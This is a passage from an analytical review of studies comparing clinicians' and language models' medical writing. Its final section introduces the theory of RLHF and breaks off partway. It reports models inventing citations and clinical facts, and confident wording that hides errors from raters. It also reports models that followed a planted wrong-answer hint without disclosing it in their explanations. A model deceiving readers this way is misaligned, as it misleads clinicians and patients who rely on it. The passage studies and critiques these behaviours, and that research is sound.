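Shemtob and colleagues instead found a small preference for clinicians' text. Seven general practitioners in England, all co-authors, invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a practitioner who had not written the record each summarized it in about 100 words. Three other practitioners in the group then scored both summaries with access to the record. The clinicians' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10, and GPT-4's 7.00.

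Accuracy does not explain the difference, since the raters' comments pointed out 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. These counts are probably low, because the raters did not search for errors systematically. Their main complaint about GPT-4 was padding. Raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in 92% of ratings for the clinicians' text, but in only 41% for GPT-4's. They also judged that GPT-4 omitted less of the important information than the clinicians did, the reverse of the UCSF discharge result. The source may matter, since a short invented record has fewer details for a model to overlook than the notes from a hospital stay.

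The raters scored GPT-4's summaries lower overall but more often said they would accept them for clinical use without edits. Whether the raters preferred the model's text therefore depends on whether preference is measured by overall score or by willingness to use the summaries unedited.

### Consent forms with better coverage and more invented details

Quality scores and error counts diverge most clearly in a study from a hospital in Beijing. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of consent forms for 70 patients who were about to receive targeted drugs for rheumatic disease. The patients' own physicians had written one set during routine care, and DeepSeek-V4-pro, a Chinese model, wrote the other from the same case information. Three rheumatologists scored each text separately, without knowing its source, rather than choosing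 between the two versions.

The model's texts had a median score of 60, and the physicians' had a median of 50. Two other physicians then traced every clinical statement back to the case information, and a third settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 19 of the model's 70 texts (27.1%) and in none of the physicians'. Typically, the model had presented a medically plausible inference as a fact about the patient. Although a consent form draws heavily on medical knowledge, a reader could find these errors by checking the record.

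Most of the model's 10-point lead, about 9.4 points, came from how well the form covered the treatment's benefits, risks and alternatives, which most of the scale's 13 items concerned. For alternatives, the model's median was 5 and the physicians' was 1. This was a real advantage in content, because patients are entitled to know their alternatives. Only one item measured fidelity to the patient's information, so a rheumatologist who caught every invented detail could hardly have changed the total. The higher score is therefore not a sign that the rheumatologists missed the errors.

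The scores on that single item are more informative. The model's texts scored 0.11 points lower (95% interval 0.02 to 0.20), and Xie and colleagues report that the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The physicians' texts had more omissions (14 texts against 6), which partly offset the model's hallucinations, so the scores don't necessarily mean that the rheumatologists overlooked the hallucinations. Inaccuracies were about equally common, appearing in 7 of the model's texts and 5 of the physicians'.

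If the rheumatologists had taken off one point for each type of error in a text, the model's texts would have lost 32 points and the physicians' 19, an average difference of 0.19. If they had missed half of the errors of each type, the difference would have been about 0.09. The interval includes both values, so we cannot tell from the fidelity scores whether these readers caught all the errors or only half of them.

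### What similar averages leave open

The UCSF discharge scores have the same limitation. The average quality scores of the two versions differed by 0.10 points, and very different readers could have produced that gap. Every reader might have noticed the missing details, taken off a little and given most of it back for brevity. Or, in 100 reviews, 40 readers might have noticed and taken off a full point, while the other 60 noticed nothing and added half a point because the text was short:

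(40 × (−1) + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = −0.10

In the second case, more than half of the readers missed the problem, but the average is the same. It would also be the same if no reader had noticed the problem and readers had slightly preferred the physicians' style.

The averages for all 100 stays can't distinguish these possibilities, so an analyst has to compare errors and scores for each stay. The UCSF design allows this because the hospitalists listed the errors, while the primary care and nursing-facility physicians gave only overall judgements. If those physicians gave lower scores to the narratives in which the hospitalists had found more errors, they were responding to the errors or to something that accompanies them. If their scores were unrelated to the hospitalists' lists, they probably missed most of the errors or thought them unimportant.

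A statistically insignificant difference in quality is also weaker evidence of equal quality than it may seem, because data that are consistent with equal quality may also be consistent with a modest difference.

### Answers that depend on medical knowledge

With no patient record to consult, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) used textbook passages as the standard of accuracy in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model turn passages into 5,543 questions with answers, and annotators checked each against its source. The annotators found hallucinations in 1,090 answers (19.7%), while 98.8% of the answers received the top mark for "plausibility".

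The study doesn't show that readers find false answers convincing, although these two figures together suggest it. The plausibility figure is the share of items that annotators gave the top mark for relevance to general practice, and a false statement about high blood pressure is still relevant to general practice. The same annotators flagged the errors, so the 19.7% includes only errors that readers caught.

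It is unclear who these readers were. Colelough and colleagues call them medically trained annotators, expert medical annotators and clinicians. But their ethics statement mentions "crowd verifiers", and they budgeted $20 an hour for annotators, which would be low for practising physicians. The study included no answers written by physicians.

A second experiment measured preference more directly. Readers saw a reference answer and anonymous answers from eight models, ranked the eight, and labelled each one good, okay or bad. Models that hallucinated less tended to get better labels, with a rank correlation of −0.71. With only eight models, chance could produce a correlation this strong about 6% of the time. Two readers who ranked the same eight answers also agreed only slightly on the order, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.18. The overall pattern still suggests that readers tend to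 prefer accurate models when they can see the right answer, which clinicians usually can't when they ask a model their own questions.

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, a survey by Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), 52 physicians each ranked three anonymous answers to each of three patients' questions. One answer came from GPT-4, one from Meta AI, and one from a verified physician on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons, but nobody checked the answers for accuracy.

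Brooks and colleagues describe the rankings as based on accuracy and responsiveness, but the instructions asked which answer "most appropriately answers the question" and added that there was "no right or wrong order". Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that some physicians may have put accuracy first and others clarity. Surgeons were the largest group, and more than half of the respondents had practised for less than five years, so many probably judged questions outside their own field. The researchers take the result as a sign that the models' answers may be clinically acceptable. They also suggest that physicians preferred organised, complete answers to quick forum replies, and the result is better evidence for that explanation.

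Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, checked whether the cited literature existed, which is a narrower test than clinical accuracy. In their study at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, five physicians submitted difficult questions about their own patients. In the blinded stage, each physician received four responses per question, all in the same layout, length and style. GPT-4o, GPT-o1 (an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning) and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, each produced one. Trained researchers, not physicians, wrote the fourth by searching the literature by hand.

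Overall satisfaction did not differ clearly, with a median of 4 out of 5 for both the models and the researchers. Ben Shitrit and colleagues report that 65% of GPT-o1's citations did not exist and that this did not lower satisfaction. Responses from OpenEvidence and the human researchers contained no invented citations, but neither scored clearly higher overall. Across all the models' responses, including those from an earlier unblinded stage, 298 of 1,344 citations could not be found. If the 65% figure is right, nearly all of these came from GPT-o1.

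Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. That fits the blinded stage poorly, because the physicians did not know which three of the four responses came from machines. It seems more likely that they did not look up the references. A false reference looks real until someone searches for it, and few busy physicians would search for all 1,091 model citations in the blinded stage, about 15 per response. The satisfaction questionnaire did not ask them to. However, they rated the researchers' responses somewhat more reliable, so they may have sensed a difference without finding its source.

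The physicians missed invented sources, but this does not show that they missed bad advice, because a correct recommendation can cite a source that doesn't exist and the study did not assess whether the recommendations were correct.

### Physicians' text that readers preferred

The most one-sided result comes from Hannover Medical School, where a drug information centre answers hospital staff's questions about medicines. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) entered 70 of these questions into ChatGPT 3.5 in the original German. Three physicians compared its answers with the centre's own. One had a year of experience, one had four, and the third, a clinical pharmacologist, had 23.

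| Reader | Preferred the centre's answer | Found wrong information in ChatGPT's | Found wrong information in the centre's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 23 | 5 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 39 | 12 |

Here the preferred answers were also more accurate, and the errors were serious. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which is part of an antibiotic combination, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. It also recommended monitoring newer blood thinners with an unsuitable test. In the centre's answers, the errors that Krichevsky and colleagues judged most important were omissions, such as failing to mention a bleeding risk.

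The readers often preferred the centre's answer even when they had found no errors in ChatGPT's. The physician with four years' experience chose the centre 68 times but found wrong information in only 23 of ChatGPT's answers, so in at least 45 cases this reader rejected an answer without noticing anything false in it. The same subtraction gives at least 37 cases for the least experienced reader and at least 31 for the pharmacologist. The readers may have found ChatGPT's answers vague or poorly fitted to the patient, since the centre's answers also scored far higher for quality of information.

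The readers also disagreed about which answers contained errors. If the pharmacologist was right about all 39, the physician with four years' experience missed at least 16 of them, a false approval rate of at least 41%. That physician still voted for the centre almost every time. Readers can therefore favour the more accurate source even when they miss many of the other source's errors, provided they can see other faults in the less accurate text.

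Blinding failed almost completely. The readers correctly identified ChatGPT's answers in 209 of 210 judgements. The length of those answers may have given them away, with a median of 186 words against 77 for the physicians' answers. All three readers were co-authors and may have expected the physicians to do better. Krichevsky and colleagues raise the possibility of a bias against machine-written advice.

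Clinicians also did better than AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In a study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes on ten qualities. According to the trade magazine RT, the clinicians' notes scored higher in every case, and the scribes' notes were consistently weaker in accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and organisation. RT does not report the scores or a count of errors. The accuracy result is a rating, but it comes from many raters and many products, so it is less likely to depend on one poor model.

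The third result favours human authors more narrowly. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, had ten specialists each answer a clinical question in 200 to 300 words with references. Three models (Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same questions after searching the PubMed database. Each specialist then judged four anonymous summaries for each of five questions they had not answered. They preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 evaluations, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance.

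They deducted a point from ten for each flaw in correctness, such as an invented fact or a misread study.

| Author | Correctness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 7.34 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 6.12 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 6.60 |

Sonnet matched the specialists on correctness but scored 0.80 points lower on usefulness, a difference just short of statistical significance. Llama scored higher than GPT-4o on correctness but lower on usefulness. In their comments, the readers valued doses, well-chosen references and the sense that an author was interpreting the evidence instead of quoting it.

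The specialists spent more than 120 hours on the evaluations, or about 2.4 hours on each set of four summaries, whereas half of the votes on MedArena took less than a minute. But the correctness scores are still the specialists' own ratings, and with ten questions, a few unusually good or bad summaries could have changed the ranking.

### What might separate the results

No single feature of the models or texts accounts for all of these results.

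| Comparison | Model | Source of the human text | Preferred or scored higher | More accurate | Who judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF discharge summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | Routine care | No clear difference | Physicians | Two hospitalists per case |
| UCSF emergency summaries | A language model | Routine care | Model | Model | The voters |
| Xie and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-pro | Routine care | Model | Physicians, for hallucinations | Separate physicians |
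| Brooks and colleagues | GPT-4, Meta AI | Online forum | Models | Unknown | Nobody |
| Ben Shitrit and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-o1, OpenEvidence | Written for the study | No clear difference | Researchers and OpenEvidence, for citations | A separate researcher |
| Shemtob and colleagues | GPT-4 | Written for the study | Clinicians | No clear difference | The raters |
| Lozano and colleagues | Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | Written for the study | Specialists | Specialists and Sonnet | The raters |
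| Veterans Health Administration | 11 AI scribes | Written for the study | Clinicians | Clinicians | The raters |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 | Expert advice service | Physicians | Physicians | The raters |

The amount of effort that went into the human text fits the preferences best. In all four comparisons that the human authors won, they either wrote their text for the study or worked for a service that exists to give careful answers. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that an answer from the Hannover centre took 30 to 120 minutes, and a senior physician approved each one. The specialists in Lozano's study were experienced authors of review articles who knew that colleagues would judge their work. The general practitioners took a median of seven minutes to read a record before summarising it, which is most of a standard ten-minute appointment in England.

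When the human text came from routine care or an online forum, the model did better or the result was close. Physicians write emergency one-liners, consent forms and discharge summaries alongside many other duties. A model that matches such text has matched what patients and colleagues ordinarily receive, but not what a physician can write with an hour to spare. Ordinary text may be the right comparison for a hospital considering the model. Ben Shitrit's study fits this pattern less well, since its human authors also wrote for the study but did better only on some questions, such as reliability and clarity.

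The pattern rests on nine comparisons that differ in many other ways. The most problematic difference is whether readers could recognise the author. Three of the four studies that favoured human text measured how often readers could identify it. Readers did so well above chance: nearly always in Hannover, 90% of the time among the general practitioners, and 64% of the time among the headache specialists, where guessing would give 25%. Carefully written text may be both better and easier to recognise. Readers may also have favoured whatever they took to be a colleague's work. Several of Lozano's readers said the summary they found most helpful was not the one they believed a specialist had written, so recognition did not fully determine their choice.

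The model's age explains part of the pattern. ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when Krichevsky and colleagues published, and it had been trained mostly on English text, whereas the Hannover questions were in German. But GPT-4 did slightly worse than general practitioners and much better than forum physicians, so the physicians' text used for comparison can matter as much as the model. Language alone does not predict the result either, since DeepSeek's consent forms were in Chinese and scored well.

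Length doesn't explain the results. In Hannover the longer answers lost almost every time. The UCSF readers found the model's discharge narratives more concise, and the general practitioners complained of padding in summaries that were supposed to be about 100 words. Experience didn't change which source readers preferred either, where researchers could compare it. The Hannover pharmacologist found more errors than either junior colleague, but all three preferred the same source.

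Readers' preferences did not depend on whether errors could be checked against a record. When readers or checkers had one, readers preferred the model's text in some comparisons and the physicians' in others. Having a record matters more for detecting a gap between preference and accuracy. Three of the comparisons show such a gap: the UCSF discharge summaries, the Beijing consent forms and the Soroka citations. In the Beijing and Soroka comparisons, people other than the raters searched for errors by comparing each item with something outside the text. In the UCSF study, physicians who had not taken part in the error search gave half of the overall scores for each case.

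In the comparisons where only the raters judged accuracy, their judgements never favoured the text they liked less. They may have judged well, or liking a text may have led them to rate it as more accurate (a halo effect). The emergency physicians rated the model's text 0.78 points out of 5 higher for accuracy. A separate search for errors in the same 99 pairs, like the one the hospitalists made for the discharge summaries, could confirm or overturn that lead.

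## Experiments that change the wording or plant errors

In the comparisons with physicians' text, the texts differed in content, length and style, so it was hard to tell which of these readers were responding to. If an experiment changes only the wording and readers then judge the text differently, the wording caused the change. The errors in those comparisons also occurred naturally, so someone had to find them before checking whether readers had noticed. Researchers who plant an error already know where it is and can count the readers who miss it.

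Counting missed errors doesn't explain why readers missed them, and a change in judgement is a mistake only if the facts stayed the same. Several of these experiments used lay readers, so their results apply to clinicians only if medical training makes no difference.

### Assertive wording and reported errors

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments with crowd workers and language models from 2023. In the first, one group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group scored the same texts for overall quality. The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from the errors and drops any kind of error that adds little. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

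This is weaker evidence of indifference to facts than it may seem, because the regression relied on the workers' own marks, so an error that nobody marked could not affect the result. The workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marks predict scores poorly even when readers care about facts.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the wording by placing an instruction, hidden from the workers, before each request to the model. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain answer, as if from someone unfamiliar with the topic, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one. A third asked for short words suited to a child, and a fourth asked for the long words and technical terms of an expert. Five models produced 1,500 texts under these four instructions and a baseline with no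 added instruction.

Separate groups of workers marked errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex each text was. The last group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although texts in simple language were also rated less assertive. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the error comparison. They themselves annotated a sample of the texts to estimate the true error rates.

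| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, crowd workers | Texts with factual errors, researchers | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The error rate the researchers recorded was twice as high in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones, but the rate the crowd workers reported was more than two thirds lower. If the workers had merely been careless, missing the same share of errors whatever the tone, their rate would have doubled too. The texts' complexity made little difference to the workers' reports.

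The researchers' rates are based on small numbers of texts. They match 6 faulty texts out of 48 for the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, a difference that chance could produce. The main result does not depend on this difference, because even if the two kinds of text had been equally faulty, the workers would still have reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones.

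A more serious limitation is that the instructions changed the content of the texts as well as their tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the workers were not looking for the same errors in each version. A stricter test would put the same false statement in a hesitant sentence and a confident one, and keep everything else the same.

The table also overstates how many errors a single worker missed. In the first experiment, four workers judged each text and the researchers took the majority verdict, counting a tie as half. If each worker has a 20% chance of spotting an error, this method detects only about 10% of errors. The second experiment used a similar procedure.

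Workers also gave more assertive texts higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may raise the score, or good texts may seem more assertive to readers. Texts written under the cautious instruction scored lowest, and those written under the assertive instruction scored slightly above the baseline. This suggests that tone itself has some effect, although refusals may partly explain the low scores.

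This correlation led Hosking and colleagues to ask whether training on human feedback makes models more assertive. They compared Meta's Llama 2, trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command. At the same quality score, workers rated Llama 2's texts as more assertive. The result is preliminary, as the researchers say, because the two models also differ in size, data and developer. Cohere had also tuned Command on human preference scores, though without reinforcement learning, so both models had learned from human feedback. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model was rated less assertive. Isolating the effect would require an experiment that trains copies of the same model in different ways.

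### Lay readers and inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested lay readers on medical text. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The answers were 56% high accuracy and 44% low accuracy by the physicians' combined verdicts.

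One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This answer is misleading but not assertive, so bad advice can seem acceptable even without a confident tone.

The lay study consisted of three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, the 96 participants who passed the screening each rated ten answers without knowing the source.

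| Lay readers' judgement | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Lay readers called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. They showed some sensitivity to accuracy, scoring the high-accuracy answers better on every measure. But the low-accuracy answers scored about as well as the doctors', and the differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. All three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words, so length does not explain the ratings. The doctors' answers were harder to follow, and some contained typing errors.

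In the third experiment, a label at the start gave the source as a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The label had little effect, except that participants trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not raise their trust in the low-accuracy answers.

An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one physician judged it accurate and three judged it "maybe" accurate, so the label does not always mean the answer was wrong. Nobody sorted the doctors' answers by accuracy for the lay experiments, so some of those may also have been poor. The 87% is therefore not strictly a false approval rate.

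A separate part of the study tested how knowing the source affects physicians' ratings, not whether they could find errors. Six new physicians, who did not know who had written each answer, rated GPT-3's and the doctors' answers about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness. Three of the original four physicians, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's answers lower on all three measures. Shekar and colleagues conclude that physicians are biased against answers they know to be machine-written.

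That is plausible, but different people made the blinded and unblinded ratings. Three physicians who happened to dislike GPT-3's vague style would have marked it down with or without a label. The statistical tests treat the 150 questions as the sample, so their very small p-values are little evidence of how other physicians would judge.

If the conclusion is right, it also weakens the lay result. The physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy knew that a machine had written them. If this biased them against the answers, they would have put some acceptable ones in the low-accuracy group, and lay readers who called those answers valid would have been correct.

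### Physicians who review drafts with planted errors

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues directly tested physicians' ability to find errors in draft replies to patients. Some health systems now use a language model to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through a portal. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 simulated patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the error was still there.

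Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed about 67% of the four faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

Epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. With 20 physicians, that would be seven to nine for each draft. Since 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the clinician checked the draft.

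In a survey, 90% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe and 70% that they were accurate, although more than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error.

The study didn't vary the wording, so it doesn't show that the model's style caused the misses. All the physicians worked from drafts, so we also don't know how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. Because there were only four errors, one that was unusually easy or hard to spot could have moved the average considerably.

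Clinicians seem to behave differently in real clinics, at least on the surface. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending. Clinicians can't pass on errors from drafts they discard, but frequent editing of the drafts they do use is only modestly reassuring, because physicians in the simulation often edited other parts of a draft and left the error in.

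### Wrong advice with a persuasive explanation

The physicians in the message study did poorly. In a skin disease experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, wrong advice with a fluent explanation misled lay people, but physicians' accuracy did not fall. The 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians did different tasks. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in August 2026.

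The lay participants looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They also saw an AI's prediction for each photograph, which was right for ten and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. The second also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, the third also saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and the fourth also saw a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

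The table shows how many percentage points the AI's prediction added to or took from lay accuracy.

| Presentation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The last row contains the study's best-known result, a fall of 21.1 points after wrong advice with a written explanation. A wrong prediction with no explanation already led to a fall of 14.6 points among lay readers, so the explanation accounts for only 6.5 points of the total. The researchers' adjusted estimate of this extra loss is 4.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The written explanations therefore probably misled people further, though the added effect could be small.

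Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points

Compared with the bare prediction, an explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, explanations would help lay readers on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Even then, a person who gets a wrong prediction is worse off for having read the explanation.

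The explanations rarely described features that were not in the image. More often, they applied vague criteria to features that were only partly present. In one case, GPT-4V defended a wrong prediction of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of an unusual but harmless mole did not match. A lay reader could see in the photograph that this was true. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

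### How far the physicians resisted wrong advice

The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, mostly of four conditions that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin. Their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and using it raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

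Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to wrong advice, but physicians who were right only 11.5% of the time could not have lost 21 points. If wrong advice with a written explanation had reduced physicians' correct answers by the same proportion as lay readers', roughly 30%, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points. About 38 physicians saw written explanations, each with two or three wrong predictions, so that drop would have amounted to three or four answers.

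Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the harm. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, the AI wrongly suggests psoriasis, and the correct answer is Lyme disease. If the physician switches to psoriasis, the AI has misled them, but their accuracy is zero both before and after. Physicians' unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so in most cases where the AI was wrong, they were already wrong too. They often followed the AI, since the share of cases in which one of their three diagnoses was correct rose from 16% to almost 60%. Counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses would better test their resistance to wrong advice.

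Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of training from that of the task. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", which the researchers define as answering correctly only when the AI was also correct. The difference was about 7 percentage points after adjustment. Participants with more experience of skin disease were also less often deferential.

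This measure has a similar problem. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still get all the relevant cases, of which there were two or three, wrong about three times out of four, and would be counted as deferential. A lay reader who ignored the AI, with 70% accuracy and two such images, would be counted as deferential only 9% of the time. On the harder task, the measure mostly picks out people who could not make the diagnosis themselves, so the students' higher rate may reflect less knowledge rather than more trust.

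The same objection applies to Xu's remark in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could benefit most from AI are often those it is most likely to lead astray. Deferential participants did have lower accuracy before they saw the AI's advice, but the definition of "deferential" makes that likely whether or not they were more trusting.

Other results suggest that physicians read the explanations more critically than lay people did. Of the four presentations, written explanations helped physicians least, although that ranking could be due to chance. A stronger sign is that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better after reading a written explanation (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). When the AI was wrong, the other presentations made physicians' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, and written explanations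 did the same for lay people.

Seeing the AI's prediction before making a decision may also matter. Half of the participants saw the prediction first, and the other half decided first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first. With about 19 physicians in each order, that is a difference of three or four people, and final accuracy was about the same for both orders. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's own account, describes expertise as a firewall that is weakest when advice arrives before the physician has formed an opinion. The data are consistent with this claim but too limited to establish it.

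Earlier trials gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that AI misled medical experts outside dermatology. They also cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues on primary care physicians and skin disease. The gap in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed when they used an AI with 84% accuracy but widened when they used one with 47% accuracy, so they evidently did not fully resist the AI's errors.

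Resisting an AI's advice is not always desirable either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines cognitive deference as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment, and adds that whether this is appropriate depends on the recommendation. In the Columbia experiment, the AI was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases, while the physicians were right in 33%. They would have done far better by copying its prediction every time, so some of their apparent caution was a failure to take good advice.

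### When medical training protects readers

*Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people's and physicians' ratings of the same texts. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness. The lay people rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them.

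These ratings do not show that the physicians saw differences in accuracy that the lay readers missed, because the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The lay readers rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice, but were not asked about accuracy. The researchers had also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, which could lower a physician's rating for completeness without making an answer harder to understand.

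Lay readers' trust in Gemini's answers rose with physicians' accuracy ratings. Lay readers found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The physicians flagged a hallucination in only one of 450 ratings. Without planted errors, we can't tell whether the models rarely invented facts or the physicians seldom noticed when they did.

Familiarity with a task probably helps. In the Hannover study of drug advice, the pharmacologist with 23 years' experience found more wrong information than either junior colleague. But the physicians in the message study missed two thirds of the errors, even though the task was much like their everyday work. In the skin study, the physicians' accuracy held steady although they struggled with the task.

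Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different things. A physician correcting a draft has to notice the error, while one making a diagnosis only has to avoid adopting it. When physicians see the model's text may also matter. Half of the physicians in the skin study had already committed to a diagnosis when they saw the AI's. Physicians given a drafted reply see it first by design, and may never work out independently what the reply should have said. This would be easy to test by asking some physicians to write down the main points of their reply before opening the draft.

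Reading time probably matters too, but none of these experiments varied it. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.60 to check a pair of texts for errors, and median pay across their experiments was just over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took under three minutes. The researchers presumably annotated more slowly and carefully, which may explain some of the gap between them and the workers, rather than expertise. A clinician who has only a minute may read more as a crowd worker does than as they would if they had an hour.

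Access to a source helps only readers who use it. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but in ordinary texts the workers still reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. To spot an omission in a reply to a patient, a reader would need the patient's record instead.

A model's explanation is a poor substitute for that record. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues gave the three models exam questions with a hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A physician reading one of these explanations would usually have found medical reasons for an answer the model had chosen because of the hint.

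## What happens when models are trained on human approval

In RLHF, raters' judgements change what the model writes next, whereas the texts in the experiments above were fixed. The theory behind this can be worked through with invented numbers. The best-known experiment offered as confirmation has serious faults, and its evaluators were not clinicians.

### How training enlarges a preference

In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training does not ruin its language in pursuit of a high score. The trained model π then maximises

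average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the price of drifting. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on a simpler way to train from preferences, gives the ideal solution:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of all the numerators, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as a divergence between the trained model and the formula's right-hand side, plus a term that training cannot affect. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is the one the formula gives.

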